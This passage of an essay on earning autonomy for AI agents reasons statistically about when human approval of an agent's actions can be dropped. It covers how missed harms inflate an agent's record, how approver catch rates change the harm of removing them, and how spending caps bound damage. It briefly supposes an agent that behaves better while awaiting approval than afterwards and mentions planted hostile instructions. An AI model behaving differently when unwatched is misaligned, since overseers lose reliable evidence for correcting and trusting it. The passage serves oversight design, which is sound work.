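After 1,000 harmless actions, as many as 0.3% of the agent's actions could still be harmful. If the agent then took 100,000 actions a year without approval, up to 300 of them could be harmful. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 harmless actions in a row.

Even this assumes that somebody would have noticed every harmful action. If people notice only a fifth of them, 1,000 apparently harmless actions provide only as much evidence as 200 fully checked ones, and the plausible rate of harmful actions rises to 1.5%. An agent's record can therefore look excellent because its approver missed the harmful actions.

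An agent's past record is also useful evidence only if its future work resembles its past work. A thousand safe deletions of temporary files are little evidence that it would delete a database safely. A new version of the model, a new tool or an attacker who plants hostile instructions can make the old record irrelevant. An agent might also behave better while it is waiting for approval than afterwards, and the record would not show this.

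The harm from dropping an approval depends on the approver as well as the agent. If the approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 of every 100 already get through, so removing the approver increases the harm by only about 16%. If the approver catches 60%, removing them makes the harm two and a half times as large. A company that looks only at the agent's record when deciding which approvals to drop could remove its best approver and keep one who catches almost nothing.

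Earned autonomy is safest when something else limits the damage. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 correct payments and the company stops approving those under $100, while software blocks anything larger. The agent's error rate could plausibly still be as high as 0.3%, so 100,000 payments a year would include up to 300 wrong ones, costing at most $30,000. Without the limit, a single wrong payment could cost more than that, and no one could have predicted it from the agent's record of small payments.
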